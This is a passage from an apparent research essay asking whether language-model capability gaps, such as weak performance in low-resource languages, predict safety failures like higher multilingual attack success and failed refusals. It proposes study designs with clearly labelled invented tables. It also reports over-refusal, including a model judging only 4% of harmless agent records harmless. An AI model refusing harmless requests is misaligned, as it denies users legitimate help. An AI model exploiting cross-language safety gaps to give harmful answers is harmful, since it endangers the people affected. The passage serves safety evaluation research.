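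The averages for single languages also show a larger drop in accuracy alongside a smaller rise in attack success. From English to Spanish, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points and attack success rose by 13.8 points. From English to German, accuracy fell by 3.0 points and attack success rose by 9.4 points.

The result is still compatible with a common cause. If a shortage of training text lowers both ability and safety in a language for every model, subtracting the language averages removes that effect. The test also measured ability by general knowledge, which may be a poor indicator of whether a model can combine a language with an unusual request. The safety prompts were specific to countries, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a country from that of its language.

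### A common cause or separate ones

Capability gaps and safety failures may have a common cause, because refusing and answering both depend on how a model represents a request. If an unfamiliar combination distorts that representation, the model may misjudge both what the user wants and whether the request is harmful. Shaib and colleagues found that one shortcut, a link between sentence form and subject area, lowers accuracy and can also lower refusal rates. The consistency training of Bu and colleagues also fits this view, because it improves safety by changing how models represent prompts.

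Capability gaps and safety failures may have separate causes, because pretraining covers far more combinations than safety training. A model can therefore know how to answer a request without having learned to refuse its harmful version. In several of the results above, safety improved while ability stayed about the same. Outside language, Slutzky and colleagues found that ability carried over to new tasks better than safe conduct did. Fu and colleagues found that language models can work out a request's unstated harmful aim and still not refuse it.

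Some safety failures also depend on capability, because a harmful answer is useful to the user only if the model understands the request and knows enough to fulfil it. Suppose that in familiar combinations a model is able to fulfil 90% of harmful requests and fails to refuse 10%. If the two are independent, it gives a usable harmful answer to 9% of requests. If its ability halves to 45% in unfamiliar combinations and its refusal failures double to 20%, the figure is still 9%. A test that counts only usable harmful answers would not detect the increase in refusal failures.

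Some benchmarks count failed attempts as safe. AgentHarm, for example, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. Of the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues published full results, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but ranked second from last on GPQA. In another test, it recognised only 4% of harmless agent records as harmless. The AgentHarm score alone can't show whether the model refused the tasks or was unable to do them.

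Both arguments are probably partly right. A common cause may explain why weak models do badly in poorly represented languages, while gaps in safety training explain failures where a model is fully capable. How well capability gaps predict safety failures depends on how many failures are of each kind.

### What a direct test needs

To find out whether capability gaps predict safety failures, researchers would have to test ability and safety on the same combinations of features in the same model. No published study seems to have done this. The comparisons across languages use an average for each language, which can't show whether the two kinds of failure occur on the same combinations.

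The figures below are invented. They show what such a test might find for 1,000 combinations.

| | Safety fails | Safety holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability fails** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Ability holds** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Safety failures occur on 20% of the combinations where capability fails and on 5% of those where it doesn't, a fourfold difference in risk. A developer who checked safety only where capability failed would test a fifth of the combinations and miss half of the safety failures. The correlation between the two kinds of failure is only 0.22, but the fourfold difference in risk would be very useful for deciding what to test first.

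Researchers need to test each combination with a harmful and a harmless version of a request, because refusing is correct for the harmful version and an ability failure on the harmless one. Apart from their aim, the two versions should be as similar as possible, with the same language, wording, length and number of constraints. XSTest's paired questions are a model for this. Researchers should also record refusals separately from answer quality. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything in an unfamiliar language would appear to fail on ability and succeed on safety for unrelated reasons, even though refusal caused both results.

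#### Controls for language, topic and rarity

Language alone could explain a fourfold difference in risk. These figures are also invented, and they split the same 1,000 combinations into two groups of languages. Each cell gives the number of safety failures.

| | Where ability fails | Where ability holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Languages with little training text** | 36 of 100 (36%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
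| **Other languages** | 4 of 100 (4%) | 31 of 775 (4%) |
| **All languages** | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Within each language group, the model fails on safety equally often whether or not it fails the ability test. A developer who already knew the language would therefore learn nothing more about safety failures from the ability test. Language would be a common cause of both kinds of failure, which would otherwise be unrelated.

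Researchers should also control for topic. A model may know little about chemistry and also have unusually strict or lax safety training on it, which would link ability and safety even if unfamiliar combinations played no part. Researchers should therefore compare combinations within the same topic, and check that the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one when both are written in plain English. Otherwise they can't tell a failure to combine features from a general weakness on the topic.

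Rarity is harder to control for, because a combination can be common in pretraining and absent from safety training. Researchers need to measure rarity separately in each, which requires a model whose pretraining and safety training data are both public. If ability failures still predict safety failures among combinations of similar rarity, something besides rarity links them, such as interference or a shared shortcut. If they don't, rarity would explain the overall correlation, but developers could still use ability failures to choose safety tests.

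Measurement can also create a false link between capability gaps and safety failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that in languages a model writes badly, safety tests can count broken grammar as a safety result. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best language model for grading replies in one language is not necessarily the best in another, and that a model's knowledge in a language does not predict its skill at judging safety in it. Speakers of each language would have to check a sample of the grades.

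The test would also have to be large. With 80 safety failures, the fourfold ratio has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 6.0, but one cell of the invented table has only four failures, too few for a reliable comparison. If a leading model failed on one combination in 1,000, researchers would need about 80,000 combinations to find 80 failures. They could start with weaker models, or concentrate on combinations that a method such as adversarial concept search ranks as risky and adjust the totals afterwards. A single ranking that predicted both kinds of failure within the same language and topic would be evidence for a common cause.
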